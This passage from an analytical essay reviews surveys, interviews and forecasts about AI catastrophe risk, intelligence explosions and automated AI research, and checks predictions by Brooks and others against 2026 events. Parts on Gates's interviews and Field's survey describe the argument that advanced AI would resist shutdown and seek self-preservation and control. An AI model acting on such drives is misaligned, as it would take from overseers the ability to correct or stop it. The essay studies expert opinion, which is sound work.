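Refusals like Dietterich's are harder to deal with. Grace and colleagues could compare groups such as senior and junior researchers, but they couldn't know the opinions of the 85 per cent of invited researchers who didn't reply. Among those who did, 38 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. If the figure for the others were half that, or 19 per cent, the figure for everyone invited would be about 22 per cent, which is much lower but still far too high to call the worry a fringe opinion.

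The University College London survey has the same problem to a greater degree. Its reported response rate of 7.6 per cent matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, and the final results cover only 4.3 per cent of those invited. People with strong opinions about AI's effects on society were probably more willing to take the survey. A bigger sample can't correct for this, and the large totals make both surveys look more precise than they are.

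People's estimates of the probability of catastrophe also depend on how fast they expect AI to advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought that AI was about five times as likely to cause a global catastrophe killing at least 10 per cent of the world's population if progress was rapid than if it was slow. Two researchers who agree about the dangers of rapid progress can therefore give very different overall probabilities if only one of them expects it.

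### Taking the danger seriously without changing course

In the Expert Surveys, the share of researchers who wanted society to give more priority to research that reduces AI's risks rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023. Respondents also read Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. A majority called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and most thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

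This is a fairly clear example of people accepting an argument and carrying on as before. They may have thought that useful work had to wait for more advanced systems, or that somebody else should do it.

The researchers were also asked how far concerns about AI's future risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 per cent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Researchers can hold this view and still give extinction a 5 per cent chance, if they think the public worries about the wrong machines for the wrong reasons. Brooks's mockery of people who predict catastrophe would have appealed to many of them, including some who disagreed with his dates.

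### Slowing down

AI researchers were divided about how fast the field should move. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 5 per cent chose "much slower", 30 per cent "somewhat slower", 27 per cent the current speed, 23 per cent "somewhat faster" and 16 per cent "much faster". Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the University College London survey of 2024, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 per cent agreed.

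By November 2026 opinion seemed to have shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, compared with the 35 per cent who preferred slower progress in 2023. This would fit the concern that employees of frontier companies expressed in *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

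But a change in the question could produce much of this increase. Of the people in 2023 who did not choose the current speed, 47 per cent already wanted slower progress, so a survey with no neutral option could have shown the field almost evenly split three years earlier. Of those who took a side in the 2024 survey, nearly 60 per cent opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, though someone could oppose that and still be happy with the current pace. "Frontier development" is also narrower than all AI progress. A university researcher or a roboticist might agree to slow down a handful of companies while hoping that their own field would speed up. The November result is therefore only weak evidence of a change of mind until we can compare its sample and exact wording with those of the earlier surveys.

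No Expert Survey seems to have appeared since the 2023 one. The even odds on an intelligence explosion, the 2047 date and the 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome all come from answers researchers gave in October 2023, before there were models trained to reason at length or agents that could do a day's programming. AI has since reached several of the milestones they were asked about, and the same researchers might answer quite differently today.

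## Interviews and surveys that ask for reasons

Researchers who expect human-level AI at about the same time can still disagree about what will follow. Brandon Rohrer, a mechanical engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2052. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist known partly for his work on robots, gave 2050 for machines that could do about 80 per cent of human jobs. Rohrer put the chance that such an AI would make itself vastly superhuman within five years at less than 1 per cent, while Nilsson put it at 90 per cent.

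### Early interviews

Both men were answering emails from Alexander Kruel, who published experts' replies between 2011 and 2013 on LessWrong, a community blog with many readers who worried about AI. In his message, reprinted in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), Kruel told recipients that the subject was possible risks from AI and asked permission to publish their answers. He wrote to well-known people he had found or whom others had suggested, so we would learn little from counting the replies, but many of them include reasons.

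Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, denied that intelligence has levels, since machines are superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He gave self-improvement no chance, because a machine that learns becomes better informed but no more intelligent. This overlooks that a machine could learn how to design a better learning program. An anonymous expert objected more convincingly that many humans had worked on AI for decades without building a machine as intelligent as themselves, so one human-level AI might do no better. David Plaisted, a computer scientist, was surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he wasn't worried himself because the problems of AI seemed so difficult.

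Some refusals were informative too. One person told Kruel that they were a roboticist, not a futurist, and generally tried to avoid speculation. This fits the idea that roboticists thought the singularity was outside their field. Another said they knew too little to express a firm opinion publicly, but might be more forthcoming in a bar.

Vael Gates had longer conversations, of 40 to 60 minutes each, with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML and found the other five through recommendations. Three-quarters said at some point in the conversation that AGI would arrive eventually. Those who thought it would never arrive most often said they couldn't see it coming from current progress.

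Gates also presented two arguments that highly intelligent systems could be dangerous: they will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the second accepted that one at some point. Those who objected often expected developers to solve such problems in the normal course of their work, catch them in testing, or keep the systems under human supervision. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse. Several of those who didn't want to work on the problem said it wasn't theirs to address.

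Gates asked about danger, so most of these objections concern danger. We can learn much less from them about why someone might doubt that AI could rapidly improve AI.

Eight of the 97 researchers interviewed listed robotics among their interests on their websites or Google Scholar profiles. Three of the eight (38 per cent) rejected the first argument and four (50 per cent) rejected the second, compared with 42 and 40 per cent of everyone who responded. These roboticists were therefore about as sceptical as the other researchers, but one person changing sides would move either figure by 12.5 percentage points. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, calls the results for different fields "chaotic" and advises against trusting them.

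### Tools and agents

Severin Field used 42 transcripts from Gates's project to design the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments, then turned the top nine into statements for people to agree or disagree with. The survey defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, a standard an AI could meet without a body.

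Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10 per cent). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Academics made up 66.3 per cent of the respondents, people in industry 16.3 per cent and safety researchers 9.3 per cent.

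These percentages exactly fit a total of 86 people (57 academics, 14 from industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others), not 111. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so the averages seem to come from only seven people. Their strong disagreement with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks is therefore the opinion of a very small group, mostly from one fellowship.

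Field describes two outlooks among the respondents. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

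The evidence for these outlooks is a set of correlations between pairs of answers, some as weak as 0.25. Some of the links are unsurprising, since anyone who believes that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI will naturally find the warnings exaggerated. The correlations also can't show whether experts form two camps or are spread between two extremes. Since 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate them, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements. Those answers are consistent for someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

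### How many knew the basic concepts

Field also asked how well people knew eight terms, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals. A machine that sorts parcels and one that proves theorems both have to keep running to do their work, so preventing people from switching them off would serve both goals, even if nobody programmed them to survive. Getting more computing power would also serve both.

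The table shows how many respondents had never heard of a term, or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same sub-goals | 63% |
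| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for estimating the probability of an outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how variables depend on their neighbours | 41% |

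In Field's survey, 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, and another 16 per cent knew a little about it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.

A person can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. And 43 per cent were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", although most people who train models use it constantly. The questions therefore partly test vocabulary, and a researcher who has thought carefully about the danger could still be unfamiliar with the terms.

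### Does ignorance cause scepticism?

People who knew more of the safety terms tended to be more concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that scepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises.

A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Safety researchers could produce most of it by themselves, because they learn the terms for their work and many chose that work because they were already worried. Suppose that 7 of 80 respondents were safety researchers, and that they scored 2.4 points higher than the others on the five-point familiarity scale. They scored about 1.7 points lower on the statement about overstated risks. If the standard deviations are 1.3 for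 familiarity and 1.19 for the statement, the difference between the groups produces a correlation of about

−(7/80) × (73/80) × 2.4 × 1.7 / (1.3 × 1.19) = −0.21

The familiarity figures are guesses, but they fit the published percentages reasonably well. Under these assumptions, the correlation would be nearly the same even if familiarity made no difference to anyone except the safety researchers. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without them.

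Even a correlation that survived this check wouldn't show whether the reading or the concern came first. A worried researcher probably has more reason to read about AI safety than one who thinks AGI is centuries away. Slight concern could also lead to reading, which could then increase the concern.

An experiment can separate them by giving people the arguments and seeing whether their views change. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about future technology, and the fourth was a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not enough to establish an effect. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Respondents also read only a brief passage, which is a poor substitute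 for knowing the literature.

Some respondents evidently knew the arguments and rejected them. One compared a passage's extrapolation from past improvements to Kurzweil's reasoning about transistors and neurons, and pointed out that many essays had already criticised it. More reading would probably not change this person's mind.

Gates, who spent much longer with each person, provides better evidence that unfamiliarity matters. People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments, a link Gates calls weak but fairly robust. Five or six months after the interviews, Gates wrote to 86 participants. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new in their work because of it. Because nearly everyone replied, it is unlikely that only enthusiasts answered.

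But these people were reporting to the person who had tried to interest them in the subject, and a lasting effect isn't necessarily an increase in concern. There was also no comparison group that had talked with Gates about something else. None of the 13 people who had said they might be interested in working on alignment later reported taking a new action. The interviews support the claim that some researchers hadn't considered the arguments before and took them more seriously once they had, but they don't show that most sceptics would do the same.

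### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

The studies by Gates and Field were mainly about danger. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked about the mechanism that might produce a singularity. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could meaningfully contribute to developing frontier models, and whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

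Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify other risks by making every AI capability advance faster. In 17 interviews, participants feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

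But 16 interviews also contained technical doubts about explosive growth. With only 25 participants, at least 11 of the 20 who called automated research a severe risk must have expressed such doubts. They took the singularity seriously without being convinced that it would happen.

### The bottlenecks they named

Computing power was the most common constraint, mentioned in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that larger data centres would solve, and others as a physical limit on any intelligence explosion. Five mentioned a shortage of good data. One researcher at a frontier company said that data limits how far self-improvement can go.

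Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because a model can already generate as many ideas as anyone wants. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Experts with decades of experience struggle to identify the valuable ones in advance, and a model trained on past work tends to learn what is typical.

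This bottleneck is closely related to the shortage of computing power. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and must test each one with an experiment. If it could first discard 90 per cent of the bad ideas while losing only one of the good ones, it would need 108 experiments instead of 1,000 and would still find nine good ideas. An AI's judgement wouldn't have to be perfect to save a lot of computing. But an AI with no judgement would gain little from producing ideas faster, because it would still have to wait for the experiments.

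Another condition was that a model must be able to evaluate its own answers. One participant at a frontier company thought models had only recently begun to do this, and that human time would stop limiting progress once they did it well enough. Another participant in the same type of job expected gradual change rather than a turning point, and objected to treating self-improvement as something nobody does today and somebody will suddenly get working.

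None of the main constraints concerned robot hands, touch or the reliability of machines in the physical world, so people can be sceptical of an intelligence explosion for reasons unrelated to robotics. The student who doubted AI's ideas did say, though, that biology and drug discovery would move more slowly because laboratory tests can take months or years.

### Who took part and who did the counting

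Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14 per cent accepted. Sceptics may have been less willing to spend an hour on the subject. Among participants, 80 per cent considered automated research a severe risk. If people with that view were three times as likely to accept as those without it, they would make up 57 per cent of everyone invited.

Even those 182 people did not represent AI researchers in general. Seven participants came from a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight from conference workshops on related research. The other ten came through professional connections made at a training programme for AI safety researchers, or through snowball sampling, in which participants recommend others to interview. Snowball samples tend to contain people who know and agree with one another. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking participants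 to recommend people who might disagree, which probably helped, but participants can only recommend sceptics they know.

They do not report how they recruited each participant. If most of the company researchers came through the safety programme's network and most of the academics through published papers, a difference between companies and universities could partly be a difference between safety researchers and other researchers.

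The way the answers were sorted is another weakness. Only one author identified the themes in the transcripts. To chart participants' positions, the team gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and had it choose a category. The team reports no comparison with independent human coders, though reducing a long conversation to a single label requires judgement. On one question, the abstract and the main text give different counts. The abstract says that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly for internal use. The main text says that 20 people gave a clear view, of whom ten expected companies to keep such models internal, six gave a mixed answer and four expected public release. Even if all the mixed answers are counted as "internal", the total is only 16.

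The 20 out of 25 could also change if another coder defined "most severe" differently. Only a large error would turn this clear majority into a minority, but we shouldn't treat 80 per cent as a precise measurement.

### Companies and universities

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided and more sceptical about explosive growth, and several thought automating AI research would require conceptual breakthroughs. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

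One explanation is that the company researchers knew more. They could use unreleased models, and a former company researcher described watching rapid progress refute one objection after another. If private information were the main cause, former employees' views should still be closer to those of company researchers than to those of academics. The four former employees had mixed views about how clear the path was, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but their information may have been out of date, or they may have left because they disagreed.

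Incentives could keep both groups from giving their honest opinions. Sceptical participants pointed out that frontier companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Academics depend on reviewers and funders. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher, speaking as an outsider, thought academics couldn't discuss it for fear of losing funding. A professor said that scepticism was part of academic culture, and that someone who didn't criticise seemed not to know enough. These accounts are better evidence of professional pressure than the single anonymous source from 2014, but they come from AI researchers, and robotics departments may differ.

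Self-selection could produce the gap even if nobody learned anything or felt any pressure. Company participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join frontier companies. Separating selection from information would require interviewing the same researchers before and after they changed jobs. Selection would be the better explanation if they were convinced before they moved. If they changed their minds afterwards, they might have been persuaded by what they saw or by the agreement of everyone around them, and asking which evidence had persuaded them would help to distinguish the two.

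Earlier studies suggest that the gap isn't simply between business and academia. In 2022, Gates found no big difference between the two in how readily people accepted arguments that AI is dangerous. In Field's survey, the 14 industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated. The gap may be specific to frontier companies, or it may be recent. It could also be partly geographical, since participants familiar with China, Germany and Britain reported much more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley.

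All three explanations could apply to roboticists, and none depends on Moravec's paradox. A robotics professor is unlikely to have seen a frontier company's unreleased models, shares the academic culture of other professors, and has chosen not to join a frontier company. A robotics professor who doubts an intelligence explosion may have the same reasons as a sceptical professor of machine learning.

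### What a study of roboticists would need

The list of participants in the 2026 study has no category for robotics. It uses only general terms, such as "professor" or "research scientist", so a roboticist could be among them, but readers cannot use it to compare roboticists with the other participants.

A comparable study would have to interview both roboticists and machine-learning researchers, and should draw them from universities, robotics companies and frontier AI companies. Otherwise, a difference between employers could look like a difference between fields. With random samples of 25 people in each field, the margin of error on a difference between the fields would be as much as 28 percentage points. With 100 in each, it would be about 14, which is small enough to detect a large difference in the reasons people give.

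The interviewers should ask for those reasons before presenting any arguments. They could then describe instrumental convergence and an intelligence explosion in plain words, so that people who know the ideas but not the terms don't appear ignorant. Two people should classify the answers independently, without knowing each respondent's field, and report how often they agreed.

Interviewers could also randomly assign half of each group to speak anonymously and the other half to speak on the record. This would help show whether roboticists stay quiet to protect their reputations.

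## Forecasts checked against events

Most of the dates people have given for human-level AI are still in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of forecasts that can be scored as one of the field's main weaknesses. But the dates for many narrower predictions have passed, and the results for robots and for software are very different.

### Ninety-five old predictions

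*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

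The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Predictions that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years were especially common, making up 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like non-expert predictions and past failed ones. They also found little support for a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

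The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet has no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were apparently those labelled "expert authority", which relied on an expert's intuition without further reasons. Brooks, Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeated the original finding.

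Sorting the forecasters by field gives a different result. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2031 for futurists, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else. Self-selection among AGI researchers could again explain part of the difference.

The database can't show which group was more accurate. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, whoever made it. The data also exclude anyone who never published a date, such as a roboticist who thought the question silly. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicate predictions and entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way.

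Armstrong and Sotala's more general point holds despite the error. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI decades ahead get no such feedback.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to mark them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. In mid-2026 he settled seven more, leaving 19 open.

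His main predictions about useful robots look good so far:

- **Physical help for elderly people with several tasks, no earlier than 2028.** He knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of them, such as helping someone out of bed.
- **Carrying a parcel from a van to just inside the front door, no earlier than 2028.** He had seen no plausible demonstration.
- **Getting around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, in a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026.** He had not seen this either.
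- **Dexterous robot hands generally available, no earlier than 2030.** This is still open.

He marked the first two as correct 18 months early. They will very probably prove correct, but they remain open until the end of 2027.

A "no earlier than" prediction is also easy to get right, since someone who expected no progress would have a perfect score. Brooks's "by" predictions are a harder test, and he has missed some of them. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. He also expected a city to close a large area to human drivers by 2031, which he now doubts will happen. Both predictions were too optimistic. But his biggest surprise was a case of complicated hardware spreading very quickly. In January 2026 he admitted that he had not foreseen the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 launches in total to 582 in eight years.

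Brooks scores his own predictions, and two of his scores are generous. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success. But these models are deep learning, as his own post explains, and he says he had no idea that they would be the breakthrough. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He still treats this prediction as open because Waymo's remote staff sometimes tell its cars what to do. Anyone who counts Waymo as driverless would probably score it as wrong.

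He judged another of his predictions more strictly. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028, and he agreed to count services like Waymo's as driverless, which made the prediction easier to disprove. He still expected to be right, because Waymo had been in five cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026.

None of these predictions gives a date for AI that writes software or does research, so the scorecard is good evidence of Brooks's judgement about robots but provides very little evidence about an intelligence explosion. The most relevant statement is his 2017 remark about how poorly programs understood code, which has held up much less well than his predictions about robots.

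### Robots outside the laboratory in 2026

Specialised robots do plenty of useful work. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. His current company, Robust.AI, has mobile robots working without remote operators in warehouses across North America. Robots with suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles. Waymo carries paying passengers, though it pulled back from driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

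General-purpose robots are far behind. In January 2026 Brooks reported that whenever humanoid companies showed visitors their robots handling objects, a person was controlling the robot remotely. The companies' plans for household robots also relied on a remote operator. The robots mostly picked things up with a slow pinch, ran for only minutes on a battery, and needed help to get up after a fall. In mid-2026 he was still complaining about "humanoid theater" in fake homes with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around.

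Brooks sells wheeled robots, so he has an interest in people doubting humanoids. But some people who make humanoids agree with him. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* story from December 2025 in which the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said the company was still trying to figure out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. The head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. Their statements are stronger evidence than Brooks's opinion because both men had a financial reason to say the opposite.

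The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar forecast in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, where he expected household humanoids to be "all demo and very little product" that year. Brooks's mid-2026 account suggests that Marcus had been right so far.

In November 2026 Robohub reported on robot swarms that learned by trial and error in simulation and kept working when researchers transferred the behaviour to real machines. This is useful progress on an old problem in robotics, but coordinating a swarm doesn't require dexterous hands. Brooks expects the hands of robots in everyday use to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036.

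### The famous dates

Roboticists and believers in the singularity have also made some much bolder predictions. By December 2026 their status was as follows:

- **Good, 1965:** an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, in the twentieth century. Missed.
- **Vinge, 1993:** greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, so by 2023. Missed. He also said he would be surprised if it came after 2030, and that is still open.
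- **Moravec, 1988:** human equivalence within forty years, so by 2028. Still open.
- **Kurzweil:** human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by about 2045. Both still open.
- **Winfield, 2014:** no robots smarter than humans by 2029. Still open.

Whether the forecasts that are still open prove right depends on what the forecaster meant. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected people to "achieve human equivalence" in their machines by 2028. Human equivalence could mean computing power or everything a person can do. He was roughly right about computing power. If he meant a robot with the full range of human abilities, his forecast will almost certainly fail, because robots still can't carry a parcel up some steps and won't match a person within two years.

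Winfield will very probably be right if "robots" means physical machines and "smarter" includes everything from social skills to learning with a body. If a program in a data centre counts as a robot, the answer depends on which abilities one compares, since AI already beats most people at mathematics and programming. His reasons have held up less well than his conclusion, because software has since improved dramatically without the whole new theories of intelligence he thought progress would need. He had regretted that there was no very large research project to work on those theories, a European proposal called Robot Companions having failed to get funding.

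Elon Musk said in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2029, and Marcus challenged him to a $100,000 bet, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. To settle such a bet, they would have to agree on what AGI means.

### Mathematics and laundry

The Expert Surveys on Progress in AI asked for forecasts about narrower abilities, which are easier to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, noted that many of the survey's milestones were forecast to be reached within ten years and would show how reliable individual experts were. The table gives two cognitive and two physical examples from the surveys.

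| Milestone | Survey | Median date for an even chance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2016 | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Met about 24 years early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Missed its date |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Still open |

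The four examples fit Moravec's paradox well, though they are too few to establish a general rule. AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry several years before software could write a good essay, but software wrote good essays first. They also expected robots to wire houses before AI could solve famous mathematical problems. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, while electricians' work was still largely safe from automation.

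The proof also settled a question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

The result favours the optimists, but it doesn't refute someone who gave a proof by the deadline a 30 per cent chance. Suppose we had equal trust in two forecasters, one who said 81 per cent and one who said 30 per cent. After the proof, the first should get 81 / (81 + 30), or about 73 per cent, of our trust. This shift is moderate, as it should be for a single question. The proof also came 14 years before the deadline, so even some of the optimists may have expected it later.

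Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They distinguished "grind", which takes a lot of predictable work, from "insight", which takes new ideas. They thought people could forecast grind fairly well, but that forecasts of insight needed much wider margins of error. Sceptics often argue that human-level AI is a long way off because it needs insights of an unknown kind. The proof weakens that argument, because AI can now help to produce the insights. But a new idea in AI research usually has to be tested in expensive experiments, whereas a proof can be checked without building anything.

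Forecasts over a single year have been better. Epoch AI reports on 421 people who predicted AI progress in 2025 for a survey by the AI Digest. Most had found the survey through its newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were very close on a test of machine-learning research tasks (1.1, against an actual score of 1.13) and on very hard mathematics (40 per cent, against 40.7). They were too high on repairing software (88 against 80.9) and too low on cybersecurity (62 against 82) and using a computer (60 against 72.6).

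Although the same forecasters were unusually enthusiastic about AI, they underestimated its commercial growth. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. However, they overestimated public concern about technology.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made slightly less accurate forecasts than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance, and none of the questions was about robots. Two people can therefore agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level machines will arrive.

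### The revisions of autumn 2026

In November 2026 several forecasters brought forward their dates for AI that could take over AI research. The main reason was a report published on 5 November by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to the Chinese news account *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026).

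METR measured progress with an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable results. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year from then on, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

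A faster rise doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up AI research, because a company can also hire more people or buy more chips. METR concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed, but called this estimate very uncertain.

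The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used these figures to estimate how much AI itself was speeding up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the answer at 1.7 times the historical pace. We can get the same figure by adding 80 per cent of the extra speed to the normal pace:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

If the index had really sped up only 1.1 times, the result would be 1.08, which hardly anyone would notice. At 2.9 times, it would be 2.52. The estimate depends heavily on a guess and on a measurement with a wide margin of error.

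Lifland and colleagues now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather use AI alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, fitted to METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These methods use much of the same recent evidence, a good deal of it from one company, so their agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to.

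The result surprised the group. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup this large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues hadn't worked out what was wrong with the model when they published, and warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made errors.

Their dates have moved in both directions before. In 2018, the median date for AGI given by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group, was roughly 2070; by the end of 2022 it was 2027, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for full automation of coding from late 2029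 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but dates that have moved this often could easily move again.

The group has also checked its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. In November, though, the group calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true because the first covers many kinds of progress and the second covers only one.

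### Who remained unconvinced

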